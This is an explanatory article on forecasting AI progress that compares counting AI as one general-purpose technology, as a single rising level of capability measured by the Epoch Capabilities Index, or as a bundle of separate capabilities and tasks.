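# Artificial intelligence as one technology or a bundle of capabilities in forecasting

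## What counts as one technology in a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) means building machines that do things that normally require human intelligence, such as holding a conversation, recognising an object in a photograph or planning a route. Forecasting its progress has become a small field. Governments want to know when to change labour and security policy, investors want to know how many data centres to fund, and safety researchers want to know how much time they have. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, extrapolate trends in computing power and build economic models. Their dates for what sounds like the same event range from a few years to most of a century away.

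Some of that spread comes from what forecasters choose to count before they look at any data. One forecaster treats AI as a single thing and asks when it will arrive or how fast it will spread. Another treats it as a collection of capabilities, such as speech recognition, software writing and robotics, each with its own pace. AI has no unit as obvious as the person in a population forecast. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme that compiled definitions of AI for lawmakers, assumes that no single definition is correct and that the choice depends on context. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field, still listed whether to measure progress by tasks or by abilities among its open questions.

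### Four ways to count

Forecasters count AI by its method, by its uses, by its measured abilities or by the work it replaces.

Counting by method gives the fewest technologies. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable values called parameters. Developers feed the network data rather than writing rules for it, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the parameters so that the network does better at a set objective. The same procedure can produce a translator, an image classifier or a game player, so by this criterion AI is one technology. Forecasters can also measure its inputs. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), estimates that leading models since 2010 have grown each year by a factor of 2.4 in parameters, 2.6 in training data and more than four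 in computing power. Someone who thinks performance follows these inputs can extend the curves without considering any particular use.

Counting each use as a separate technology gives the largest number. *The myth of the monolith*, a Brookings Institution essay by Kerry and Mishra (2025), draws on a public catalogue of machine-learning results that covers more than 20,000 tasks, from predicting the properties of molecules to sharpening video. Kerry and Mishra grant that these tasks share mathematical building blocks, but point out that most systems for driving and medical imaging are specialised models, so progress in chatbots need not carry over to them. Some of their own evidence points the other way. Business surveys show general chatbot-style models taking over functions that once belonged to specialised systems, including medical imaging. Kerry and Mishra interpret the general model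 as a front end to specialised systems that still perform the tasks. If they are wrong, the number of uses could keep growing while the number of underlying technologies shrinks.

A forecast can also use an intermediate unit, the *capability*, which is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as writing software or reading X-rays. The OECD has drawn up nine capability scales, including language, vision, problem solving, social interaction and the manipulation of objects. Each runs from level 1, which covers trivial problems solved long ago, to level 5, which is full human equivalence. A system reaches a level only if it shows most of what the level describes consistently and reliably, so one impressive demonstration is not enough. The OECD's experts put the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 for language and vision, and at level 2 for manipulation and for robots acting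 on their own.

These ratings are two years old, and the OECD expected many researchers to dispute them. The experts rated different AI systems on different scales. The creativity rating of 3 is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while typical language models got a 2. The manipulation rating is based on robot arms in factories. No single machine in 2024 had the whole profile. The division into nine scales was also the experts' choice, and data would be needed to show whether the underlying abilities advance separately.

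The remaining criterion is work. A *task* is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and jobs and industries consist of many tasks. (Computer scientists also use "task" for a test problem, which is the sense in Kerry and Mishra's catalogue.) Economists tend to count by task because wages and output depend on who or what does the work. An OECD (2026) measure of occupations' exposure to AI capabilities shows why the result can differ from a count of abilities. Language and reasoning systems are most relevant to some occupations, and robots and machine vision to others.

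A forecast about artificial intelligence could cover a chatbot that answers an insurer's customers, a program that looks for tumours in scans, and a robot that packs boxes in a warehouse.

| Criterion | Chatbot | Radiology reader | Warehouse robot | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Neural network, trained on text | Neural network, trained on images | Neural networks, trained on images and movements | One |
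| Use | Customer service | Diagnosis | Order packing | Three |
| Ability | Language | Vision | Vision and manipulation | Three |
| Work | Answering a policyholder | Reading a scan | Moving an item from shelf to box | Three |

People disagree about the "one" in the top row. Kerry and Mishra would point to three models with three sets of training data. A forecaster who classifies by method would answer that a better way of training networks helps all three, which is true up to a point. Hobbs and colleagues report that robots lag because good data on physical movement are scarce and skills learned in one setting often fail in another. A forecaster who counts one technology will therefore tend to expect the robot's progress to follow the chatbot's, while one who counts abilities will want to see the robot's own record.

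### A forecast that splits AI first

*Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Denver, added AI to International Futures, a computer model of 186 countries that runs to 2100. It divided existing AI into six technologies and scored each from 0 to 10 as of 2015. Machine learning and computer vision got a 3, language processing and the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices and sensors) a 2, and robotics and reasoning a 1, though one heading in the paper gives robotics a 2. Each technology then grew at its own rate, estimated from test results, market size and the volume of research.

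General AI, meaning a single system with human-like ability in all areas, appears in the model when reasoning scores 5 and the other five capabilities score 10. From then on, a single machine IQ replaces the six scores, starting around 60 and climbing towards 200 as reasoning improves. In the base case, a basic general AI could arrive as early as 2040, one of average human intelligence between 2046 and 2050, and superintelligence, far beyond any human, around 2090. Scott and colleagues also ran the model with progress at roughly double speed, which moved general AI to about 2030, and at half speed, which moved it past 2050.

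The forecast depends heavily on dividing AI into six categories. General AI has to wait for reasoning, the category with the lowest score and the slowest growth, so the headline date is largely a guess about that one category. A single index for all of AI would have had no slowest category to wait for. The dates also do not quite fit the rule that general AI waits for the slowest category, because language and robotics take until about 2050 to reach a 9 or 10, yet general AI may appear a decade earlier.

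The categories are also of different kinds. Machine learning is a method, vision and language are abilities, and the Internet of Things is closer to a use. Scott and colleagues acknowledged that the six overlap, and they credited one method, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), with much of the recent progress in vision, language and machine learning, but they still gave the three separate growth rates. The language forecast was badly wrong. A score of 10 meant near-human transcription and translation, plus complex conversation on topics the machine had not specifically prepared for. Much of that had arrived by 2025, when, according to Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems matched humans on a test of translation quality for widely spoken languages. Robotics, which the model projected would reach 10 at about the same time as language, was still well behind. The Denver group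 correctly expected the categories to progress at different rates but misjudged which would progress faster.

More recent exercises still differ on the unit. Hobbs and colleagues score the OECD's nine capabilities separately in four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They add variants in which some abilities hold the rest back, such as "Digital-Only AI" and "Forgetful AI". The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a single scale of capability with three steps: AI beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or beats experts at virtually all of them. It treats adoption, job losses and industry concentration as separate uncertainties. Two of its scenarios can therefore share the lowest step even though one has little adoption and disruption and the other has a good deal of both.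 But the British scale would make it hard to distinguish a world of brilliant software and clumsy robots, which has its own set of scores in the OECD paper, from one where the robots keep up. Neither group attached probabilities to its scenarios, so the two sets can't be scored against each other in 2030.

### Takeoff, dominance and diffusion

Most arguments about the future of AI concern how fast it will advance, who will control it, or how quickly people will use it, and each of these questions has its own term.

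*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that does some of people's work to AI that does all of it or far exceeds it, and takeoff speed is how long this takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, describes two ways to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, calling minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades or more slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, which would still be extraordinary growth. Because Bostrom's measure tracks ability and Christiano's tracks economic output, the two could disagree if a laboratory made great advances that it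 had not yet released. Whether a forecast tracks a single level of ability or a list of tasks matters to takeoff because a single level can pass human level all at once, while a long list of tasks is fully automated only when the hardest one to automate is done.

*Dominance* is a lead in AI large enough for one company or state to prevail over its rivals generally. If a forecast treats AI as one technology measured on a single scale, whoever leads is ahead in everything, but if it treats capabilities separately, a company ahead in writing software may be behind in robotics.

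*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use by people, firms and governments. A forecast that treats AI as one technology can give it a single adoption curve, but its uses face different regulators, costs and customers, so they may spread at different rates. Diffusion can also decide who gains power. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the country that spread a technology through its economy over the country that invented it.

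### Two meanings of "one" and two of "many"

A *single-technology view* is a forecast that describes AI in terms of one thing, and a *bundle view* is one that describes it in terms of many things that can advance, spread or stall separately. Each label covers two quite different ideas, and conflating those ideas causes a good deal of confusion in the debate.

People who call AI one technology can mean different things by it and reach nearly opposite forecasts. Some mean that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, the economists' term for one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is an example. It took decades to raise factory productivity, and many firms and countries shared the gains, so forecasters who compare AI to electricity tend to expect slow change and no lasting winner. Others mean that AI is a single ability that increases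 over time. They think the important event is when it passes human ability, because AI can then do nearly everything, including the research that improves it further, and whoever gets there first may stay ahead.

Forecasters can give different dates without disagreeing. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, since the researcher is predicting when an ability will first appear and the economist is predicting when its consequences will follow. Even within one survey of AI researchers, rewording the question moved the median date by decades.

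"Many" is ambiguous too. It can mean separate capabilities, in which case the forecaster asks which ones will arrive, in what order, and whether progress in one helps the others. It can also mean separate tasks, in which case the forecaster asks how much of the economy's work AI does and whether the work left to people holds back the rest. Capabilities and tasks do not match one to one, because a capability such as fluent writing serves thousands of tasks, while packing a box takes several capabilities at once. If a program could read scans as well as any specialist, a forecaster who counts capabilities would consider the question of radiology settled. A forecaster who counts tasks would still have to ask who does the radiologist's other work, such as talking to patients, advising surgeons and taking responsibility for mistakes.

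## The view that AI is one general-purpose technology

Economists who describe AI as one technology usually have electricity in mind. They draw on Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who argued in 1995 that a few technologies, which they named general-purpose technologies, drive growth across whole economies for decades. Such a technology rarely solves a problem by itself. An electric motor can turn a shaft anywhere in a factory, but the owner still has to work out how to take advantage of that. Most of the gain comes from what users invent around the technology, so these economists expect large gains from AI but expect them to take time.

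### The three tests

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition gives three tests for a general-purpose technology: wide use, continued improvement and further inventions by the industries that adopt it. An important invention can fail these tests. In *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electric current. Light bulbs raised productivity growth while they spread, and the effect faded once the market was full. The dynamo affected growth for much longer because people kept finding new uses for electric power.

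The tests describe parts of one feedback loop, in which invention in the core technology makes invention in its uses more profitable, and vice versa. Suppose a manufacturer introduces a smaller, cheaper motor. Toolmakers can now build a drill with the motor inside, which was not worth designing before. The drills sell, demand for small motors rises, and the manufacturer has a reason to spend more on the next improvement.

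The loop also explains the delay, because neither side's investment yields much until the other side invests. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, point out that the theory treats this as a coordination game with more than one stable outcome, so poor motors and few uses can reinforce each other just as good motors and many uses can. Even when the loop runs well, it brings some losses at the start. The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, collect the reasons found in formal models: people and money move from making things to developing the new methods, old machines and skills lose their value, and some industries have to wait until the core technology is good enough for them.

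### Electric motors in American factories

The standard example comes from Paul David, who compared the dynamo with the computer to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s.

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steel shafts about three inches thick ran along the ceiling for the full length of each floor, with leather belts connecting them to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, everyone in the room stopped work.

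A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. For years afterwards, owners replaced the steam engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old system of pulleys. This could save fuel or let a mill use distant water power, but the work itself stayed the same. Engineers then divided machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Only this last step, which David and Wright call unit drive, let owners change the factory's layout freely. They could put up lighter single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to carry shafting, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

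At the turn of the century, steam still supplied around 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Electricity's share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity barely responded for most of this period and then responded very strongly. Devine gives indices for manufacturing in which 1879 equals 100:

| Year | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
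|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by about 47% in the thirty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per dollar of plant is more telling, because it had been falling for forty years before the trend reversed. David and Wright find the same break in *total factor productivity*, which compares output with labour and capital combined. It grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

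Electricity was probably not the only common cause. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories. Cheap power had also waited on politics, because large regional utilities could grow only after they escaped regulation by town governments. David and Wright attribute the surge to the meeting of these developments, and their comparison with Britain supports them. British factories electrified later but faster, and by the end of the 1930s they had about caught up with American ones. Their productivity growth also picked up, but only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Two countries with much the same technology got very different amounts out of it. (Jeffrey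 Ding's theory of national power starts from differences of this kind.)

### The productivity J-curve

The factories' delay was real, because for decades owners had not yet made the changes that would pay. The way statisticians measure the economy can delay the recorded gains further. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology spends heavily on things that national accounts mostly miss, such as retraining staff, redesigning procedures and reorganising data. Economists call the results *intangible capital*. Statisticians count a machine the firm buys as part of the economy's output, but if employees spend a year rebuilding the business around it, statisticians record their hours as an input with no matching output.

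Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building intangible capital. Later, when firms use that capital to raise output, measured productivity is too high, because the capital was never counted and the whole gain is counted as productivity. Over time, measured productivity falls below its true path and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Syverson (2022), in a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reduced the correction to one line:

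g* = (1 − η) g + η (i − k)

Here g* is true productivity growth, g is measured growth, and η is intangible investment as a share of all output, including intangibles. The growth rates of intangible investment and the ordinary capital stock are i and k. The formula assumes that the stock of intangibles grows as fast as ordinary capital. As an invented example, suppose that at an early stage intangible investment is 4% of output and grows by 30% a year, while ordinary capital grows by 3% and measured productivity by 1%. True growth is then about 2%, twice the official figure. If intangible investment later stops growing, while capital grows by 5% and measured productivity by 2%, true growth is about 1.7%, so the official figure overstates it. The error depends on how fast intangible investment grows relative to the capital stock, so heavy but steady investment causes hardly any distortion.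 This is why Syverson found very little distortion for research and development.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer the size of the intangible investment from stock prices. Earlier research had found that each dollar of a firm's computer hardware and software went with about $12 of its market value, and they treat most of the excess as intangible capital. This is the weakest step, since well-run firms may simply be worth more and also buy more computers, so Syverson also calculated the results with much smaller ratios. On the main estimate, productivity was 11.3% above its official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, with software accounting for most of the gap. *Unveiling the J-curve*, by the Belgian economists Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, avoids stock prices by using records of transactions between firms to measure spending on software, design, training and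 organisation. It also finds a J-curve, at the level of individual firms.

Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after 2004, and Syverson concluded that the J-curve does not explain the slowdown. Correcting for the J-curve adds more to growth before 2004 than after it, which makes the slowdown slightly worse. AI spending before 2020 was also too small to matter. In a rough calculation for Australia in 2022, he found that if each dollar of the $1.9 billion spent on AI brought $5 of unrecorded investment, true GDP was about 0.4% higher than reported.

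Economists disagree about whether the United States has reached the rising part of the J-curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's case that it has. Official statisticians cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, and Brynjolfsson calculated productivity growth of about 2.7% for the year, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He called this the start of a "harvest phase", but said that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm it. Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm, as The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, and was unsure whether there is a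 J-curve. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggested that the country could still be on the falling part.

Daniel Rock, a co-author of the J-curve, agrees with Brynjolfsson about the upturn but not entirely about its source. He told Andrew McAfee, for *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, that the statistics probably reflected the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI was too new. If Rock is right, one good year of productivity growth is little evidence of what chatbots have done. The larger difficulty is that weak productivity figures fit both the early part of a J-curve and a technology that disappoints. To tell them apart, economists would need direct measures of intangible investment, like the Belgian ones, made while the investment is happening.

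### How AI scores on the tests

Two recent studies apply the three tests to generative AI and reach similar conclusions. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a study for the OECD, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) find that generative AI has considerable potential to qualify as one and already appears to show all three characteristics. They expect that productivity gains may take time and will come notably through the inventions that generative AI prompts, and that achieving the full gains will depend on government policy.

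In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues assess the evidence for each criterion of a general-purpose technology. AI was used by about 17% of firms in a representative American survey, against 88% in a McKinsey survey that leans heavily towards large corporations. To judge continued improvement, they set aside test scores, because a model that scores higher only by using more computing power does not raise productivity. They look for more performance at the same cost, and find it. A $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip delivered 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price per trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to about $20. Better methods also halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months up to 2024.

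The evidence that generative AI prompts further inventions is less convincing. Baily and colleagues count as such inventions ChatGPT itself, a conversational interface to models that people had mostly reached through programming tools, along with coding assistants, software that connects AI models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork or debug programs. Most of their named examples come from AI developers and other technology companies, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had in mind inventions by the industries that use the technology. The AI equivalent of the unit-drive factory would be an insurer or hospital that had rebuilt its work around AI. Baily and colleagues call it an open question whether organisations will change that much. They cite Bresnahan's observation that firms adopted earlier kinds of AI mostly where they needed to reorganise little, as in companies that had been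 digital from the start.

### An invention in the method of invention

Baily and colleagues also call generative AI an *invention in the method of invention*, meaning something that, like the microscope, makes research itself more efficient. They see four ways it could do this. It can fill gaps in imperfect observations, such as a blurred image of a distant galaxy. It can analyse material that was previously too laborious to study, such as the attitudes expressed in millions of documents. It can simulate a drug trial or industrial process, so that a smaller organisation can do the research. And it can draft literature reviews and grant applications, though they leave open whether this saves time once someone has checked the drafts.

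The second label matters for a growth forecast. An ordinary improvement raises the *level* of productivity once, so growth is faster while the improvement spreads and then falls back. A better way of doing research raises the *rate* at which new improvements arrive. Suppose new ideas add 1% a year to productivity and AI makes research 20% more effective, so that they add 1.2%. After ten years the economy is about 2% more productive than it would otherwise have been, which a modest one-off improvement could match. After thirty years it is 6% ahead and after fifty about 10%, and the gap is still widening. This assumes that ideas stay equally easy to find. If the easy ones run out, a single improvement in research methods speeds up growth only for a time, and AI would have to keep making research more effective for the higher rate to last.

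There is little direct evidence that AI is already having this effect. Baily and colleagues report that an index of American AI patents began to climb in 2018, after the invention of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), and has been about 50% higher since 2019. Patents on language, vision and speech rose further. But this increase was complete by 2019, well before most researchers had a chatbot, and AI patents are evidence of research on AI rather than of AI helping with other research. Their other indicators are more relevant. In Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, computing and scientific occupations account for a much larger share of use than of employment. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research on calls with investors. Both indicators show that researchers use AI, but not how much more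 they discovered as a result.

Baily and colleagues also questioned whether generative AI can grasp the underlying structure of a problem or merely applies rules of thumb. That doubt has weakened in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The doubt is more plausible in fields where discoveries depend on slow experiments.

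### Hindsight and timing

Economists have generally identified general-purpose technologies in retrospect, because, as a business-school dissertation by DeSantis (2024), *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, notes, these technologies can take decades to show their full effects. The dissertation instead tracks how widely AI had spread by 2020, using data on start-ups, investment, patents, publications and national strategies, and concludes that AI qualifies. These measures are available early, but they reflect expectations as much as results, and many of them would have shown similar growth for a technology that investors badly overrated.

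Researchers have also applied the term freely to other technologies. Vannuccini and Prytkova list studies that used it for carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA. In 1999, when proposed lists already included the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system, David and Wright doubted that history was long enough to hold so many separate revolutions. If researchers give technologies the label this easily, forecasters can't learn much from it about any one of them.

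Calling AI a general-purpose technology also does not tell forecasters when a productivity boom will come. American computerisation in the late 1980s had reached about the stage that factory electrification had reached around 1900, but David and Wright warned against using this to predict a boom some twenty years later. A resemblance between two curves may be coincidence, and a technology's path depends on business and policy decisions that nobody has made yet. The wait has also varied. The surge from electrification came about forty years after the first electric motor in a factory, while Baily and colleagues put the gap for solid-state computing at some fifty years. The computer boom was also shorter than the word "sustained" suggests, since growth slowed again after 2004.

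Defenders of the concept can reply that it was never meant to set a date. It offers a list of things to watch, above all whether users are changing how they work, and a reason not to give up on a technology because its first twenty years look dull. I think defenders concede a lot with this reply, because a forecast that allows any delay is hard to prove wrong.

### One technology or a system

Vannuccini and Prytkova object to the general-purpose label on different grounds. They think the concept was made for a single technology, while AI is a system of at least three (hardware, software and data), each with its own producers, regulation and pace of change. Chip manufacturing is an old industry with a few giant firms, while the market for data is opaque and its rules are unsettled. AI's users also have different needs. Makers of self-driving cars want accurate software and chips that draw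 little power, whereas drug companies want software whose reasoning they can inspect and access to medical records protected by privacy law. Vannuccini and Prytkova see many parts and many industries all affecting one another, rather than one core technology exchanging improvements with its users. They prefer the term *large technical system*, which historians use for infrastructure such as telephone networks.

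They also found that AI fell short on the tests for a general-purpose technology. It had many uses, but no more than about 3% of American firms were testing or using any one AI technology in 2017. Firms could usually do the same job another way. The delays came from suppliers struggling to obtain data, chips and skilled staff, not from customers slow to reorganise.

Some of this, including the adoption figures, is now out of date. In 2021 they could describe neural networks as tied to a particular function, with rare exceptions, but a single language model now writes software, summarises contracts and answers customers. The argument about systems has held up better, but it applies to electricity as well. Factories needed power stations, transmission networks, motors and new buildings, and adoption did not speed up much until the price of power from central stations fell during the First World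 War. If a system of parts cannot be a general-purpose technology, then electricity, the best example of one, does not qualify.

If Vannuccini and Prytkova are right, a shortage of chips or usable data can delay some uses of AI while others advance quickly, so forecasters need to track AI's parts separately.

### Broad, slow at first, and without a sudden break

Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to produce a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, though its size and timing could vary widely. They expect the first gains at firms that need to change least, such as software companies. Other industries would follow at different times as they work out their own methods, so national productivity would rise gradually. There may be a setback if companies build more data centres than customers need. They also point out that machine learning and other digital technologies already contribute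 to the recent growth trend and that their effect may be fading, so generative AI would have to make up for any decline before it could raise growth above that trend.

Even the electric boom was gradual compared with forecasts that AI will transform the world within a few years. In the 1920s total factor productivity rose by about 76% in American manufacturing, but by only 22% in the whole private economy, or roughly 2% a year, because farming and other sectors gained much less. A similar decade for AI would be among the best in modern economic history, but the change would not be sudden.

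The strongest objection to this forecast is that AI can write software and plan work, so it might do part of its own installation. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so electrification went only as fast as owners, engineers and building contractors could reorganise. Brynjolfsson has described a small group of "power users" who automate whole streams of work and finish in hours what used to take weeks. If ordinary firms could soon do the same, the delay would be much shorter than it was for electricity. Those who favour the comparison with electricity reply that most of the delay comes from things AI cannot settle alone, such as regulation, training, old equipment that still works and managers who have to agree to the change. They therefore expect AI to reach nearly every industry over decades, with modest gains at first and larger ones later, and no sudden break from the economy's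 previous path.

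## The view that AI is one rising level of general capability

Forecasters who compare AI with electricity track how far it has spread through the economy. Another group also treats AI as one thing but tracks the ability of the best systems. These forecasters think AI has a general level of ability that rises from year to year, and that the important events come when it passes certain thresholds, such as being able to do all the work of a company's programmers. AI could pass some of these thresholds before most firms have reorganised to use it.

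People who hold this view point to how companies build AI. In the mid-2010s, developers normally trained separate systems for translation and question answering. Companies now train one large language model, a neural network that learns mainly from text, and use it for both tasks, as well as for writing software and solving mathematical problems. Repeating the same training method with more data and computing power usually produces a model that is better at most things.

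The LLaMA models, which Meta released in February 2023, are a simple example. The four models had about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and they scored 11%, 21%, 44% and 54% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. On an index that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many tests, they score 96, 100, 107 and 110.

If all abilities rise like this, a forecaster does not need a list of them. Spending on computing power, the price of chips and the quality of training methods have all changed fairly steadily, so she can extend one curve and estimate when it will cross a threshold. She also does not have to guess which abilities will advance quickly, a guess the Denver group got badly wrong for language.

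The threshold that matters most to people who hold this view is the point at which AI can do AI research and so help to raise its own level. (Whether this would make progress explosive is a separate argument.)

### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters who track AI as one level of general capability can't rely on a single test for long. Most *benchmarks*, the standard tests of AI systems, stop being useful within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right. They also can't distinguish between very weak models, which all score zero.

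*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale, and Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Google DeepMind funded the research and two of its employees took part, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as independent.

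Each AI model gets one number, its capability, written C. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A formula links them to the score that the model should get on that benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. It stays near 0% while the model is far too weak for the benchmark, reaches 50% when capability equals difficulty, and levels off near 100%. The slope sets how steeply the curve rises.

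Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, in which a model writes machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 above the difficulty of both. For ARC-AGI, 4.6 times 0.21 is 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. For WeirdML, 4.6 times 0.08 is 0.37, which gives 59%.

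| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A steep benchmark distinguishes models well only within a narrow range of capability. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. At a capability of 162.5, the level of the best model in June 2026, the formula gives scores of about 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML, so by then only WeirdML leaves much room to measure further improvement.

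In practice, researchers know the scores and have to infer the capabilities from them. If a new model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, both results correspond to a capability of 150. If its WeirdML score is only 49%, that result corresponds to 145 instead. The method allows just one capability per model, so it assigns a value between the two and treats the remaining differences as noise. They might be noise, but the model might also be better at puzzles than at machine learning, which the method cannot record.

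Models that never took the same test can still share a scale if other models connect them. Epoch AI published scores from an early version of the index that give an example. LLaMA-7B got 11% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GPT-4o mini got 91% on GSM8K but only 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems. GPT-5, at its medium setting, got 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. GPT-4o mini's two scores indicate how much harder the competition problems are than the school ones, and this is enough to place LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 on one scale, at 96 and 150.

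Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with three scores or fewer. A computer program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The program did not use release dates or computing power, so the method did not assume the steady rise in capability with release date that it found.

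Epoch AI has since changed the fitting procedure to produce a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. By mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable. It must exclude those that rank models through head-to-head contests, because the formula requires a score between 0 and 1.

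### Fourteen points a year

The record has passed between companies many times since 2023. These are some of the models that held it:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

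The pace changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to do this. Its trend line reached 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record.

The actual record was at the top of that range. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a trend of 14 points a year, Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early. One model ahead of the trend could be luck, and the uncertainty ranges are too wide to rank GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 with confidence.

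Ho and colleagues tested how well a forecaster would have done by simply extending the trend line from the data available at the start of September 2024, just before the reasoning models came out. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, so this is a fairly good result for such a crude method, but a forecaster who cares about takeoff would most want to know about this kind of change in pace.

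They also tested whether the index could give early warning of an acceleration in progress. In simulated data, a doubling of the pace usually became visible within two to three months. But the procedure raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. In the real data, it placed a near-doubling in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model.

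Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found that three sped up by a factor of two to three when reasoning models arrived. These were the index itself, a combined score for mathematics, and the *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds in half its attempts at tasks that take a person an hour. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, rose at the same rate throughout, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived.

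The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, so companies can train a model by letting it try millions of times and rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI accepts that models may not have improved as quickly at work that is harder to check. If so, some of the 14 points a year reflects progress in a few subjects that the benchmarks favour. Ho and colleagues had already warned that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

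### Effective compute

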